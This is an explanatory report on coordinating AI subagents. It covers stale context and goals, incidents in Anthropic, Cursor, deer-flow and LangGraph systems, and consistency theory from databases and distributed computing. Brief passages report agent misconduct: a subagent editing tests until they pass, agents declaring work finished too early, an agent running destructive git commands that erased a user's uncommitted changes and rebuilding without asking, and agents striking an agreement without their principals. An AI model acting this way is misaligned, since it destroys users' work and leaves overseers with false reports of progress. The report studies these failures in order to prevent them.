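When all the subagents work for one user, the orchestrator can settle a conflict or refer it to that user. This is harder when they work for different people. *MPAC* (2026), a proposed protocol for such cases, uses the term "principal" for the person or organisation an agent answers to. It offers three ways to resolve a conflict: the principals agree, they apply a policy they agreed on earlier, or they refer it to an arbiter they have both accepted. In the contest between the Mythos 5 agents, the agents made the agreement without their principals, so it fits none of these.

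Subagents need to know who is in charge, but that isn't enough to keep them pursuing the right goal. Vaid's agents had the rule against cheating in their instructions, and some of the models that took over from GPT-4o-mini could name the right goal but failed to pursue it. In their work on constraint drift, Li and colleagues propose keeping each safety rule in a signed record outside the agents' conversations. The record includes the rule's version, scope, priority and expiry date, and a program checks important actions against it. A developer could store a subagent's goal the same way and add the names of anyone allowed to revise it. However, Li and colleagues designed the scheme for safety rules and have not shown that it prevents displaced goals.

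Access controls can also enforce part of this, since a subagent that cannot cancel another team's booking has to ask for the room or report that it is stuck. Asking takes time, and delegation would lose much of its benefit if subagents stopped over every small conflict. A brief should therefore name the people or agents who may change the goal and the conflicts the subagent may settle by itself.

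## What has gone wrong in running agent systems?

Developers and users have reported many of these failures in systems they were running. In most of the incidents below, the model did roughly what its context called for, but the context was flawed. A brief was vague, a subagent started from an old copy of the files, or an error message made a successful job look like a failure.

### Vague briefs in Anthropic's research system

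Anthropic's Research feature uses subagents to search the web and a user's documents. In Anthropic's account from June 2025, the lead agent at first wrote very short briefs, and the semiconductor searches described earlier were one result. All three subagents researched the semiconductor shortage, but the brief didn't specify a period or divide the topic, so each had to guess its share. Anthropic then taught the lead agent to write the fuller, four-part briefs it now recommends.

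The account gives no figures for duplicated or misdirected searches before or after this change. It reports that a system with Claude Opus 4 leading Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2% on an internal test. That result compares a whole system with a single agent, so it doesn't show how much the better briefs contributed.

Early versions of the lead agent also started 50 subagents for simple questions and searched endlessly for sources that did not exist. Anthropic added rules of thumb to the prompt for scaling effort to the task: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research. Early agents also distracted one another with too many updates, which is a reason not to correct stale beliefs by sending every update to every agent.

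Users complained that Anthropic's agents were "not finding obvious information", and Anthropic could not tell whether the agents had searched badly, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. It found the causes only after it began recording full traces. Human testers also noticed that agents preferred content farms to academic PDFs and personal blogs, a problem the automatic tests had missed. Adding advice on source quality to the prompts helped fix this.

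When Anthropic releases a new version of its agent system, some agents are halfway through a job, and new prompts or tools could break their work. Anthropic therefore runs the old and new versions side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one.

### Cursor's move from locks to planners

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, tried running hundreds of coding agents on one project for weeks. The main project was a web browser written from scratch. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) described the results, and a month later *Towards self-driving codebases* (also by Lin) went through the designs in order.

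| Design | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Equal agents claim tasks in a shared file, using locks | Agents held locks too long, forgot to release them or edited the file without one |
| The same file, with version checks instead of locks | Less waiting, but agents remained confused and avoided hard tasks |
| A planner, an executor that leads the workers, and a judge that decides whether to continue | Each round waited for the slowest worker, and the fixed plan could not adapt |
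| One executor that also plans and runs continuously | It stopped agents, did work itself and declared the project finished too early |
| Planners that can create subplanners, with separate workers | Some overlapping edits and a small, steady number of errors, which Cursor accepted |

With locks, 20 agents did about as much work as one to three because they spent most of their time waiting. More prompting did not get them to use the locks properly. Replacing the locks with version checks worked better, but the checks protected only the file. An agent could still choose a small, safe task even when it had full information about what the others were doing. No agent was responsible for the whole browser, so the work went on for long periods without progress.

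Giving one agent responsibility for the result solved much of this. But Lin concludes that this agent, a combined planner and executor, had too many roles at once. It had to plan, explore, start workers, check on them, review code, merge their changes and decide when to stop.

In the final design, a root planner is responsible for everything the user asked for and writes no code. It can hand part of the job to a subplanner, which becomes fully responsible for it. Each worker has its own copy of the code and doesn't communicate with other workers. When a worker finishes, it sends its planner a handoff that lists what it did, what it found, its concerns and any departures from the task. The planner therefore receives some of the unstated assumptions that an ordinary summary would leave out, provided the worker noticed them. A planner that had judged its work finished can start planning again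 when a handoff arrives.

Cursor also tried to limit drift by telling agents to regularly rewrite their notes rather than add to them, putting reminders of the goal in their standing instructions, and encouraging them to challenge their assumptions. These measures helped, but Lin reported in January that Cursor still needed periodic fresh starts to combat "drift and tunnel vision".

Cursor at first required every commit (a saved set of changes) to be completely correct. A single typo could then halt the whole system, because many agents left their own tasks to try to fix the same error. Cursor now tolerates some errors and recommends a final repair pass before release.

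The user's instructions were also incomplete. Agents told to implement web standards spent time on obscure, rarely used features. They also used outside libraries, although the browser was supposed to be written from scratch. The instructions for a later run listed the libraries agents must not use, which corrected the problem. Because these faults were in the original instructions, an orchestrator that relayed them perfectly would still have passed on the faults.

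Lin found that prohibitions such as "No TODOs, no partial implementations" worked better than reminders to finish the job. Salle and colleagues found that summaries tend to drop such rules, so a prohibition may work well only while it remains in the context.

The final system ran for a week without human intervention and peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor changed the instructions as the designs evolved and didn't compare the designs in a controlled test, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the new structure.

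### Sixteen agents and a C compiler

Locks worked better in another large project. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler without an orchestrator. Each agent chose what to do next, usually the most obvious remaining problem.

An agent claimed a task by adding a text file, such as "parse_if_statement.txt", to a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, Git forced the second to choose another. When an agent finished, it merged the other agents' changes into its copy, uploaded the result and deleted its claim. A new session with an empty context then took the next task, relying on progress files that earlier agents had kept up to date.

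Cursor's agents all needed the same lock to use one coordination file. Carlini's agents each locked a separate task, so a slow agent did not hold up the others. This difference probably explains much of why Cursor's scheme stalled and Carlini's did not.

The claims stopped helping when the agents tried to compile the Linux kernel. The earlier work was many separate failing tests, but the kernel was effectively one enormous task. Every agent reached the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes. Each agent's goal was reasonable, but because all 16 had the same goal, they made no more progress than a single agent would have.

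Carlini solved this with GCC, a compiler already known to work. A new test program compiled a random selection of the kernel's files with GCC and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the kernel failed, the fault lay in the files Claude's compiler had handled, and the agent could narrow them down further. Different agents got different files and so found different bugs. Some pairs of files still failed together although each worked separately, and Carlini needed another method to find them.

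The tests also had to represent the real goal accurately. Carlini warns that without a nearly perfect test, Claude "will solve the wrong problem". Late in the project, new features often broke old ones, so he added automatic checks that blocked such changes. The compiler still did not meet the requirement that it be built from scratch. Its code for an early stage of starting Linux was too large to fit, so it calls GCC for that stage, which Carlini describes as cheating.

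The project took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working Linux kernel for three types of processor, so the collisions did not prevent useful results. But the GCC method requires a trusted program that already does the same job, which most projects lack.

### Software that loses a list or changes the order of actions

Sometimes the software around the agents corrupts what they share, even when the agents do nothing wrong. In *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, Khan (2026) studied a case in deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance. Users could see a to-do list while the agents worked, but it disappeared when the run ended.

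Deer-flow, which runs on LangGraph, had a bug that could erase its to-do list without giving an error. In LangGraph, agents and tools share named fields of data, and by default each new value in a field replaces the old one. According to Deer-flow's own test for the bug, a later step returned an update with a blank to-do list, and LangGraph replaced the existing list with the blank one. Khan reproduced this with two to-do items, both of which vanished. They survived when the field had a reducer, a rule for combining old and new values.

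The repair then made the application stop with an error, because a to-do component from LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, defined the same field in an incompatible way. Removing the reducer brought back the original loss. Khan concludes that all the components must define the field the same way. The components' developers had made incompatible assumptions, much like the two subagents that both divided the price by 100.

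In the bug report, a list disappeared at the end of a run. The report doesn't show that this made a subagent do the wrong work, although an agent relying on such a list would lose track of what remained if it disappeared midway. Khan found a similar loss in Letta, where several agents can share a block of memory. In a test repeated six times, four agents simultaneously read a plan and each added its next step. Other agents' versions overwrote 18 of the 24 additions. Letta's documentation warns of this and advises giving each agent its own section.

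Another LangGraph problem can leave an agent with a false belief about the order of its own actions. A model can request several tool calls in one turn, and a LangGraph component called ToolNode starts them all at once. The quickest finishes first, whatever order the model asked for. Khan gave models a job with five steps:

1. Create a database.
2. Update its structure.
3. Fill it with data.
4. Build a search index.
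5. Send live traffic to it.

GPT-4o-mini requested several steps together in all 30 trials, and the actions happened out of order in 22 of them. Some runs sent live traffic to a database that did not exist yet. Llama 3.2 requested steps together in only three of 30 trials, two of which went wrong, and Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. When every tool took the same amount of time, the order was always correct.

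The problem was not visible in the conversation record, because ToolNode lists results in the order the model requested the calls, even when the actions happened in a different order. A developer or reviewing agent that read the record would conclude that everything had gone to plan. Running the calls one at a time removed the error in all 33 cases with several calls.

Khan used the real LangGraph component and real requests from the models, but the tools only simulated their work and delays. The 22 failures in 30 trials therefore do not estimate the failure rate of any running system. The fault is real, though, and at least one LangGraph user had already asked for a way to run tools in sequence. The fault also affects single agents, so an orchestrator cannot assume that a subagent's log lists events in the order they happened.

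### Subagents with the wrong files or instructions

Coding tools often give each subagent a worktree, a separate working copy of the project's files, so that subagents don't overwrite one another's work. But the copy may lack the user's latest changes. According to Anthropic's worktree documentation, a subagent's copy in Claude Code normally starts from the main version on the shared server. That version doesn't include changes the user hasn't uploaded. If the shop's owner had just rewritten the discount code on their own machine, the database subagent would convert the old version.

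A setting introduced in Claude Code v2.1.133 in May 2026 lets users start from their local version instead. According to the release notes, one command for creating worktrees had used the local version since v2.1.128 and now went back to the server's version, so the same command could give an agent different files before and after an update. Claude Code also takes a subagent's instructions from the main conversation, even if the worktree contains a different version of them.

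An agent's worktree, its own copy of the code, can also become outdated during a long job. The open-source orchestrator Marcus creates each worktree only once, when the agent starts, according to its documentation page *Git Worktree Isolation*. Marcus now requires each agent to merge the others' finished work before starting a new task.

Subagents may also fail to receive their instructions. Trellis' *v0.5.3* (2026), the release notes of another open-source tool, describes a small program that was supposed to add the specifications to each subagent's context. On Windows it sometimes silently failed to run, so subagents worked without their specifications. The developers added a second way to load them.

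An update can also give subagents too much context. Marcano describes a Claude Code update after which a standard call created a fork that inherited the whole conversation, instead of a subagent that saw only its prompt. A demonstration that relied on separate subagents still passed all its checks, because the session was new and there was almost nothing to inherit. In a longer session, the same demonstration would have given every subagent material it was not meant to have. According to Anthropic (2026), fork mode has been on by default in interactive sessions since August, and users can turn it off.

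An orchestrator can also add outdated material to a brief. In a Cursor forum post, *Orchestrator agent pollutes and overrides prompt context passed to sub-agents*, Kolev (2026) reported asking a subagent to "open PRs for all of these changes", meaning to submit them for review. The subagent already had the team's rules for doing this, but the orchestrator turned the request into a long brief with its own procedure, a guessed branch name and old task lists. Kolev found that this confused the subagent and made it fail or ignore its original instructions.

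A Cursor employee replied that the orchestrator was following its instructions, which call for a highly detailed description because subagents can't see the conversation. The employee also wondered whether the model was partly to blame. Kolev wanted Cursor to pass on the user's words with little or nothing added. That would have kept out the old task lists, but a subagent given only those words might not know which changes "these" referred to. The best brief would probably have included the user's exact words and a current list of the changes, and left the procedure to the subagent.

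Prejsnar (2026) describes a more destructive case in *Agent parallel subagents overwrite dirty worktree / destructive git recovery wastes tokens*. Prejsnar, who had many uncommitted changes in Git, asked Cursor's agent to reorganise a program and not to stop until every task was done. The orchestrator started several subagents in the same folder and gave them overlapping files to edit. They overwrote one another's work, and the attempted recovery apparently used Git commands that erase uncommitted changes. The agent then began rebuilding what it had lost instead of asking what to do.

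A Cursor employee confirmed in reply that nothing had coordinated which subagent could write to which files, and said the company had seen this before. An automatic mode had let the destructive commands run without approval. The employee advised requiring approval for such commands, blocking the most dangerous ones and giving parallel tasks separate worktrees. A new Git worktree contains only committed files, so the subagents would have started without the user's recent work unless the user committed it first, which the employee also recommended.

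Orchestrators can also be wrong about their subagents' progress. In deer-flow, the bug report *Subagent task completes internally but parent task result fails* (2026) describes subagents that finished their work while the lead agent received a report of failure. A bug in the code between them caused the error. A related report, *Subagent completed task still renders as running* (2026), adds that the user's screen still showed a finished subagent as running. An orchestrator that receives a false report of failure might repeat the work or tell the user that it had failed. The project has closed both reports.

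### Why the incidents give no failure rate

People can report only the failures they notice. Prejsnar noticed a failure because files disappeared. When a subagent works from an outdated file but writes plausible code, the developer may never notice a problem, or may blame the model rather than the file if the code fails later.

LangGraph normally stops with a fixed error message when two parallel steps write to the same field. Khan searched GitHub for this message and found it in bug reports or proposed changes from 34 projects outside LangChain. LangGraph shows no message when a later step overwrites a field, so the search could not find cases like deer-flow's missing list.

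The message can also appear when no information is at risk. A user in the LangChain forum thread *Deep Agents* got it for an identification number that never changed. Calculating a failure rate from a list of 34 projects would also require the number of projects or runs that had no such problem.

Even a careful count might not apply to other systems. Khan ran six example applications on AutoGen, another agent framework, and looked for outputs based on values that had since changed. The applications without shared data produced none in 500 runs, but one in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace produced 90 in 100 runs, so an average over both kinds would not describe either.

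The companies' accounts have a different bias, because Anthropic and Cursor sell agent tools and their posts describe projects that ended well enough to publish. The posts are still good evidence that particular failures occurred, especially where they describe the company's own mistakes in detail. But we can learn little from them about projects the companies abandoned or problems that remained after the final redesign.

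Some companies may already have much of the data for a proper estimate. Anthropic monitors how the agents in its research system make decisions and interact, without reading individual conversations. Its account describes how developers use this monitoring to find faults, but gives no rate per run or per handoff.

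## What does the theory of distributed systems say about agents that act on old information?

In computing, one part of a system often acts on information that another part has just changed, because processors keep their own copies of memory and databases serve many users at once. The theory that grew out of this problem describes stale facts precisely and applies to stale goals too. It includes a proof that when messages can get lost or arrive late, a group of agents can never all be certain that they all hold the new goal. However, the theory mostly assumes that each participant does its own job correctly, which subagents often don't.

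### What an agent sees when it reads

Any store that agents share has a rule, often unwritten, for when one agent's change becomes visible to another. A classic rule is sequential consistency, which Leslie Lamport defined in *How to Make a Multiprocessor Computer That Correctly Executes Multiprocess Programs* (1979). It requires every run to give the same result as if all the operations had happened one at a time in some order, with each processor's operations in the order its program specifies.

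Suppose two agents must not edit the pricing file at the same time. Before editing, each writes a flag that means "I am editing" and then checks for the other's flag. Under sequential consistency, whichever agent checks last will see the other's flag, because both flags are in place by then. If the store can process an agent's read before its earlier write, both agents may see no flag and start editing. Lamport's paper uses a two-processor version of this example. In a later note, Lamport recalled that synchronisation methods assumed every processor used the same word of memory, when each used a copy in its own cache. Agents with separate contexts have a similar problem.

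Sequential consistency does not require the order of operations to match the order in which they happened in real time. If the database subagent changes a price from 19.99 to 1999 and then messages the checkout subagent about it, the checkout subagent may still read 19.99, because the rule allows an order in which the read comes before the change. According to Jepsen, which tests distributed databases, processes under this rule can read arbitrarily old state.

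Herlihy and Wing, in *Linearizability* (1990), describe a stricter rule that prevents this. Each operation must appear to take effect at a single instant between its start and its end. The price change finished before the checkout subagent began to read, so the subagent must see the new price, 1999. Jepsen recommends linearizability for cases like this, where one process tells another about a change through a separate channel, as orchestrators do whenever they send a message about a file.

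Unlike sequential consistency, linearizability also holds for a whole system if it holds for each store within it. Herlihy and Wing's *Axioms for Concurrent Objects* (1987) gives an example of two queues that are each sequentially consistent but whose combined history is not. A task list and a file store could likewise each pass their own tests and still give inconsistent results when agents use them together.

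Weaker rules let a store keep working when its parts can't communicate. Under causal consistency, an agent that sees a change also sees the earlier changes that led to it. If the database subagent converts the prices and then posts a note that they are now in cents, a checkout subagent that reads the note will also find the converted prices. Two agents may still see unrelated changes in different orders. Eventual consistency guarantees only that all copies will agree at some point after the changes stop. With only this guarantee, the checkout subagent could read the note but still find the old price of 19.99, treat it as cents and charge 20 cents.

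Even linearizability guarantees only that a value is current when an agent reads it. An agent that reads a price at 10:00 gets the right one, but may not use it until 10:10, when the price may have changed.

### When two agents read before either writes

Databases group reads and writes into transactions, each of which takes effect as a whole or not at all. *A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes what can go wrong when transactions overlap. In a lost update, two agents both read a stock count of 100. One adds 20 and writes 120. The other adds 30 to the 100 it read earlier and writes 130, so the first agent's 20 items disappear from the record. The four agents in Khan's Letta test had the same problem when they overwrote one another's additions to a plan.

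Snapshot isolation prevents lost updates. Each transaction reads from a snapshot of the data as it stood when the transaction began. Before accepting the transaction's changes, the database checks whether another transaction has changed any of the same records since then. If so, it rejects the transaction under a rule called first-committer-wins. In the stock example, the second agent would have to start again from 120.

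According to *A Critique of Snapshot Isolation* (2024), a snapshot keeps a transaction's view of the data steady even if the database never checks for conflicts. A subagent's worktree is like a snapshot without that check, because it gives the subagent a steady view of the code but nothing checks for conflicting changes until someone merges them.

First-committer-wins misses conflicts between agents that write to different records. Berenson and colleagues call one such conflict write skew and illustrate it with bank accounts whose combined balance must not fall below zero. Suppose two accounts hold $50 each, and two agents each withdraw $90, one from each account. Both agents see a total of $100 and consider their own withdrawal safe, but the final total is −$80. In a similar case, a set of tasks may not total more than eight hours. Two agents each count seven hours and add a one-hour task,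 bringing the total to nine.

A stricter standard, serializability, requires transactions to produce the same result as if they had run one at a time in some order. It prevents write skew, but the database must then check for conflicts with what each transaction read, and reads are much more common than writes. *Aurora DSQL* (2026), a paper on one of Amazon's databases, explains that the system offers only a strong form of snapshot isolation. Its designers help customers avoid write skew by, for example, arranging their data so that two changes that could together break a rule must write to the same record. Agents that add tasks could likewise be made to update a shared total of hours, so that the second agent's write would fail.

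### Why agents are harder than transactions

Khan, who reproduced the deer-flow bug described earlier, models an agent's work in three stages: reading the shared state, generating output and writing the result. In Khan's example, a booking agent reads a travel date of 14 June. While the agent spends several seconds drafting the reservation, the user changes the date to 21 June. The agent then books a flight for 14 June, even though every component has worked as designed.

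The generation stage can last from seconds to hours. If an agent locks its data for that long, others that need the data have to wait. If it works from a snapshot, others will probably have changed something by the time it finishes. Berenson and colleagues warned in 1995 that snapshot isolation is probably a poor fit for long updates that compete with many short ones, because the long updates are rarely the first to write everything they write. They noted that locking would also cause a real problem in that situation.

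A database also tracks which records a transaction has read, whereas an agent may have got the price from a file, a web page, its brief or a summary of an earlier conversation. If nobody recorded that source, a version check can't test whether it has changed. *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* (Yu, Ni and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents' dependencies on one another's work are usually implicit.

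If a database rejects a transaction, it discards the changes and the program tries again. But an agent may already have sent an email or made a payment, which the system cannot undo. The agent's second attempt may also turn out differently, because a model can give different answers to the same input.

Finally, two pieces of work can conflict in meaning without involving the same record. In the shop example, two subagents each added code that divided prices by 100. If the orchestrator had instead run them one after the other, and the second had looked only at its own files, the second would still have added its division and partners would still have advertised the item at 20 cents. That result is wrong even though it is serializable, meaning that it matches the result of running the tasks one at a time.

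Database theory avoids this difficulty by requiring each transaction to leave the data consistent if it runs alone, a requirement that subagents don't reliably meet. A stricter check would detect outdated information if the second subagent had read the pricing code before the first changed it, but it wouldn't help if the second subagent had never opened that code.

### How quickly a reading goes out of date

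If relevant changes arrive at an average rate *r* and an agent works for a time *T* between reading and acting, the chance that its reading is out of date when it acts is 1 − exp(−*rT*). This chance rises as *T* gets longer.

With one relevant change every 30 minutes on average, the results are:

| Time between reading and acting | Chance that the reading is out of date |
|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds, as in a short database transaction | About 6 in a million |
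| 20 seconds | 1.1% |
| 2 minutes | 6.4% |
| 10 minutes | 28% |
| 1 hour | 86% |

The third and fourth rows show why it helps to read again before acting. An agent that works for ten minutes but rereads the price two minutes before it writes cuts its risk from 28% to 6.4%, provided it revises any work based on the old price.

The formula assumes that changes arrive independently and at a steady rate, and that the agent reads once at the start and acts at the end. Real changes often come in bursts. A developer may edit a file five times in ten minutes and then leave it for a week. The long-run average rate would then overstate the risk on quiet days and understate it while the developer is working, which may be when the subagents are running.

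Subagents also cause changes, so adding more of them can raise *r* as well as speed up the work. If each of 19 other subagents makes one relevant change every 30 minutes, an agent that works for ten minutes has a more than 99% chance of acting on an old reading. This example is extreme, since an orchestrator would normally try to give subagents separate parts of the work.

The formula applies to one agent, and the risks to several agents may not be independent. Suppose an orchestrator reads a price once and puts it in the briefs of 20 subagents, each of which works for ten minutes. There is a 28% chance that all 20 act on an old price; otherwise, none do. If each relied on a different fact, and those facts changed independently at the same rate, at least one subagent would almost certainly have an old reading. The average number affected would be about 5.7 in both cases. But when subagents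 share a source, their agreement is weak evidence that a fact is current, because they can all repeat the same outdated value.

### Khan's anomalies and levels

Khan defines four anomalies that can occur when agents share state. In the first, stale generation, agent A reads a record, agent B changes it, and A then commits work based on the old value. Formally, the times must satisfy

A's read < B's write < A's write,

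and the value that A read must differ from the one that B wrote. The snapshot that A read may have been perfectly accurate at the time. To prevent the anomaly, the system has to make sure that what A read still holds when A commits.

Khan arranges the anomalies into five levels of protection. Each level also prevents everything that the levels below it prevent.

| Level | Anomaly it adds protection against | What happens without that protection |
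|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | All four anomalies are possible |
| L1 | Stale generation | An agent commits work based on a value that another agent has changed |
| L2 | Causal cascade | An agent's work stands although the system has withdrawn an earlier step that it relied on |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | Two actions take effect in a different order from the one the agent intended |
| L4 | Phantom tool | An agent chooses a tool and calls it after someone has removed it |

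The four protections could be added in 24 different orders, and Khan chose the order of the levels partly for practical reasons. A store that prevents phantom tools but not stale generation, for example, would not fit any of the five levels. Developers should therefore ask which anomalies a store prevents, since a level number may not describe it well.

Khan tested a detector for these anomalies on three kinds of GPT-4o team, with 100 sessions of each. In the first, an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote to it, and stale generation occurred in every session. In the second, an executor started only after a planner had finished, and the rate was 1%. In the third, a reporter, a triager and an engineer handled a support ticket in partly overlapping steps, and the rate was 35%.

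The first team's schedule made the anomaly inevitable and the second's nearly ruled it out, so these figures do not estimate how common it is in practice. Khan presents the pilot as a test of whether the detector can distinguish such workloads.

Many of the stale readings also had no effect on the agents' decisions. Khan took cases from the sessions, gave the agents the newer value and checked whether their decisions changed. The reviewer's decision changed in all 43 cases and the engineer's in 18 of 33, but the editor's never changed in 100 cases, because it was writing its own definition and did not depend on what it had read. So although every session of that team had an anomaly, only about 30% of its anomalies affected a decision.

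In all of these cases, the agent had read a record that was still empty. Khan tested outdated values in a separate experiment, where an agent set the priority of a ticket. Replacing the old value with the new one changed the priority the agent chose in 150 of 200 cases.

In a repeat of the pilot, snapshot isolation cut the support-ticket team's rate of stale generation from 33% to 3%. In the three sessions where it still occurred, the reporter wrote the ticket twice, and the triager read only the first version. The triager then passed on its conclusion without writing to the shared record, so the system never checked what it had read. A research subagent does much the same when it reads files and returns a report. To catch stale reads there, the orchestrator would have to check a report's sources before using the report.

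Khan also ran the detector on MAST's public traces. Of the 1,242 traces, Khan could convert 600 to the right format, and the detector found no stale generation in them. Few of those traces had agents reading and changing the same record, so the result is weak evidence about systems where they do. In a separate analysis of 16 common designs, Khan found six in which one agent could read a record while another changed it. When Khan ran those agents at the same time, the anomaly occurred in all 20 trials of each design, with all three model families tested. Whether several agents can change the same record seems to matter much more than the choice of model.

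### Can every agent be certain of the new goal?

A separate line of theory covers what agents in a group can know about each other's knowledge, which matters when they all have to switch to a new goal.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) starts from an old puzzle. Two generals will win if they attack together, but either will lose if he attacks alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who might be captured. General A sends "attack at dawn", and the message arrives. A does not know it arrived, so General B sends an acknowledgement. But B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A will not attack without it, so A has to acknowledge the acknowledgement, and so on.

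No number of messages can make the generals sure of attacking together. Suppose some number were enough, and take the smallest. It must be at least one, because the generals cannot coordinate without messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must attack together or not at all, the receiver must attack even if the message does not arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary, which contradicts the choice of the smallest number.

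These agents lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each message adds at most one level to this chain. *Common knowledge revisited* explains that for a fact to become common knowledge, every agent would have to learn infinitely many new facts. Halpern and Moses prove that communication cannot create common knowledge if messages might not arrive, or if they always arrive but have no limit on their delay.

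The second result may fit subagents better. Software on one machine rarely loses a message, but a subagent won't take in an update until its next step, and a long tool call can delay that step by an unknown amount. Suppose an orchestrator tells two subagents to keep the interface in dollars. Each subagent can learn of the new goal, and the orchestrator can learn that both have received it, but the three can never all be certain that all of them are certain.

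A shared goal file does not automatically make all these levels of knowledge the same, because each agent acts on the copy in its context. Halpern and Moses note that the levels become the same if every processor's knowledge comes directly from the contents of a common memory.

Only exactly simultaneous action requires common knowledge. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge that many real systems can achieve. If all messages arrive within a known interval of one another, agents can be sure that they will all act within that interval. If messages always arrive but may take any length of time, agents can be sure that everyone will act eventually. If messages may never arrive, agents can't be sure even of that, although a system can still make coordination very likely.

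Halpern and Moses use the term "window of vulnerability" for the period when some agents have switched and others have not. In the shop, the checkout could charge $1,999 for a $19.99 item during this window. The simplest solution is to remove the need for the subagents to agree. They can work on separate copies, at different speeds, and the orchestrator can release all the changes in one step.

### What acknowledgements, version numbers and expiry times achieve

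Ordinary safeguards provide limited guarantees that are often enough. Each one leaves some uncertainty.

| Measure | What it achieves | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement | The orchestrator learns that a subagent received the new goal | The subagent doesn't know whether its reply arrived, and it may not act on the goal |
| Version number on each goal and piece of work | The orchestrator can reject work done under an old goal | The subagent may waste time on the old goal, or put the new number on old work |
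| Expiry time | A subagent that gets no renewal stops by a known time | A late renewal stops useful work, and the clocks must roughly agree |
| Agreed switching time | All agents change goals at the same reading on their own clocks | Messages must arrive before that time |

Halpern and Moses give the conditions for the last measure. If clocks differ by at most δ and every message arrives within ε, an orchestrator that sends a message at time *t* can name *t* + ε + δ as the switch time, because each recipient will have the message by the time its own clock shows *t* + ε + δ. For example, if clocks differ by at most one second and messages arrive within a minute, the orchestrator can send a message at 10:00:00 and safely tell everyone to switch at 10:01:01. For subagents, ε has to include the wait until the subagent's next step.

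An expiry time also limits how old a belief can get. If a price expires two minutes after an agent reads it, and the price changes every 30 minutes on average, the agent has at most a 6.4% chance of acting on an outdated price. The program that runs the agent should enforce the expiry time, because the agent may ignore it.

Version numbers are probably the most useful of these measures for delegated work. If the owner's second message creates version 2 of the goal, the orchestrator can refuse to merge anything done under version 1. The subagents then do not need to be certain what the others know. The program should attach the number when it delivers the goal, so that the subagent cannot relabel old work by mistake.

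This does not work for emails, payments and other actions that take effect before the merge. For those, the program should check the version immediately before the action, much as PlanFence does with the facts behind a plan. The goal could still change between the check and the action, but if that gap lasts ten milliseconds and the goal changes every half-hour, the chance is about six in a million.

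### Does the theory cover goals as well as facts?

In a March 2026 position paper that reports no experiments, Yu and colleagues argued that nobody had formally defined consistency for memory shared by several agents, and that no framework could detect or classify violations. They divide the problem into two parts. The first is when and in what order agents see one another's changes, which the classical rules cover. The second is what an agent should do when it reads records that are out of date or contradict one another.

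Khan's definitions and detectors, published in June, solve some of the first part. They apply to records that have names and logged values, and Khan describes them as an adaptation of classical ideas, with no new theory of concurrency. The second part remains open. The detectors can catch a change to a price, but not a contradiction between "keep the interface in dollars" in one record and "convert every price" in another.

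The theory can cover stale goals if the system stores goals as records. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) treats task lists, permissions and commitments as stored state, just like remembered facts, because any of them can authorise an agent's next action. Once the owner's request is a record with a version number, a subagent that follows an old version has made a stale read. Protection against causal cascades also helps, because an orchestrator that withdraws a plan must also deal with the work based on it. In Khan's live test of that protection, supervising agents withdrew their plans in 0%, 15.5% or 44.5% of sessions, depending on the model family.

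Consistency rules do not determine who may change a goal. If a neighbouring subagent overwrites the goal record without authority, every later read from a linearizable store will return the unauthorised goal. The *Always-On Agents* survey therefore examines what permits each piece of stored state to influence an action, who may use it, where it came from and whether its effects can be reversed. The survey covers 435 works and finds that they focus more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing or repairing it.

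The theory doesn't help when a goal is distorted. If the orchestrator's brief leaves out the rule about past invoices, every agent can have the latest version and still rewrite the invoices. The theory also doesn't help with displacement, since the database subagent that edits the tests until they pass has an up-to-date goal in its context.

Halpern and Moses treat a processor as knowing everything that follows from the information it has. Language models fall well short of this. In Kim and colleagues' test, for example, a small model acknowledged a new objective but did not act on it. The impossibility results still apply, because an agent cannot know more than an ideal processor with the same information. But a protocol that would work for ideal processors may fail with real agents, so developers have to test the protocol on the agents themselves.

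## Which shared stores stop subagents from acting on or overwriting old information?

A shared store can reliably reject work based on records that have since changed, and several designs did so in every trial. But a rejection doesn't make the agent reconsider its work, and a store can accept two changes that make no sense together. Most stores also never check whether an agent is still working toward the right goal.

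The designs differ mainly in when they deal with a conflict: before an agent starts, when it submits its work, or afterwards.

| Design | What it blocks | What it lets through | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lock: an agent reserves records before it reads them | Changes to those records while the agent works | Conflicts over records that nobody locked | Waiting |
| Version check: the store compares versions when an agent submits its work | Writes that rely on changed records, if the check covers those records | Old information that the store doesn't know the agent used | Redoing refused work |
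| Automatic merging: the store combines all edits by fixed rules | Lost edits | Edits that don't work together | Repairs after merging |
| Governed memory: each entry has an author, an audience and a status | Reading by agents outside the audience; outdated entries that look current | Mistakes by agents that never look an entry up | Slower writing |
| Undo steps: each action has another that reverses it | Jobs left half finished after a failure | Harm done before the reversal | Writing and running the reversals |
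| Delayed effects: emails and payments wait until checks pass | Irreversible actions that fail the checks | Mistakes that the checks don't cover | Delay |

### Locks and version checks

With a lock, the checkout subagent in the shop example first reserves the price record. If another agent already holds it, the subagent waits or gives up. Otherwise it reads the price, writes its code, saves the result and releases the record. Nobody else can change the price while the subagent holds the record, so the price is still current when the subagent saves its work.

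With a version check, the subagent reads the price without reserving it, and the store saves the record's version. If the version has changed by the time the subagent submits its work, the store rejects the work, and the subagent must reread the price and start over. The store must compare the versions and write the work in one uninterrupted step, or another agent could change the price in between.

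Khan ran the three teams from the previous section with no protection, with locks and with snapshot isolation, a form of version check. Each combination ran for 100 sessions on GPT-4o. Locks eliminated stale generation in all three teams. Snapshot isolation eliminated it in all but the support-ticket team, where the 3% described earlier remained.
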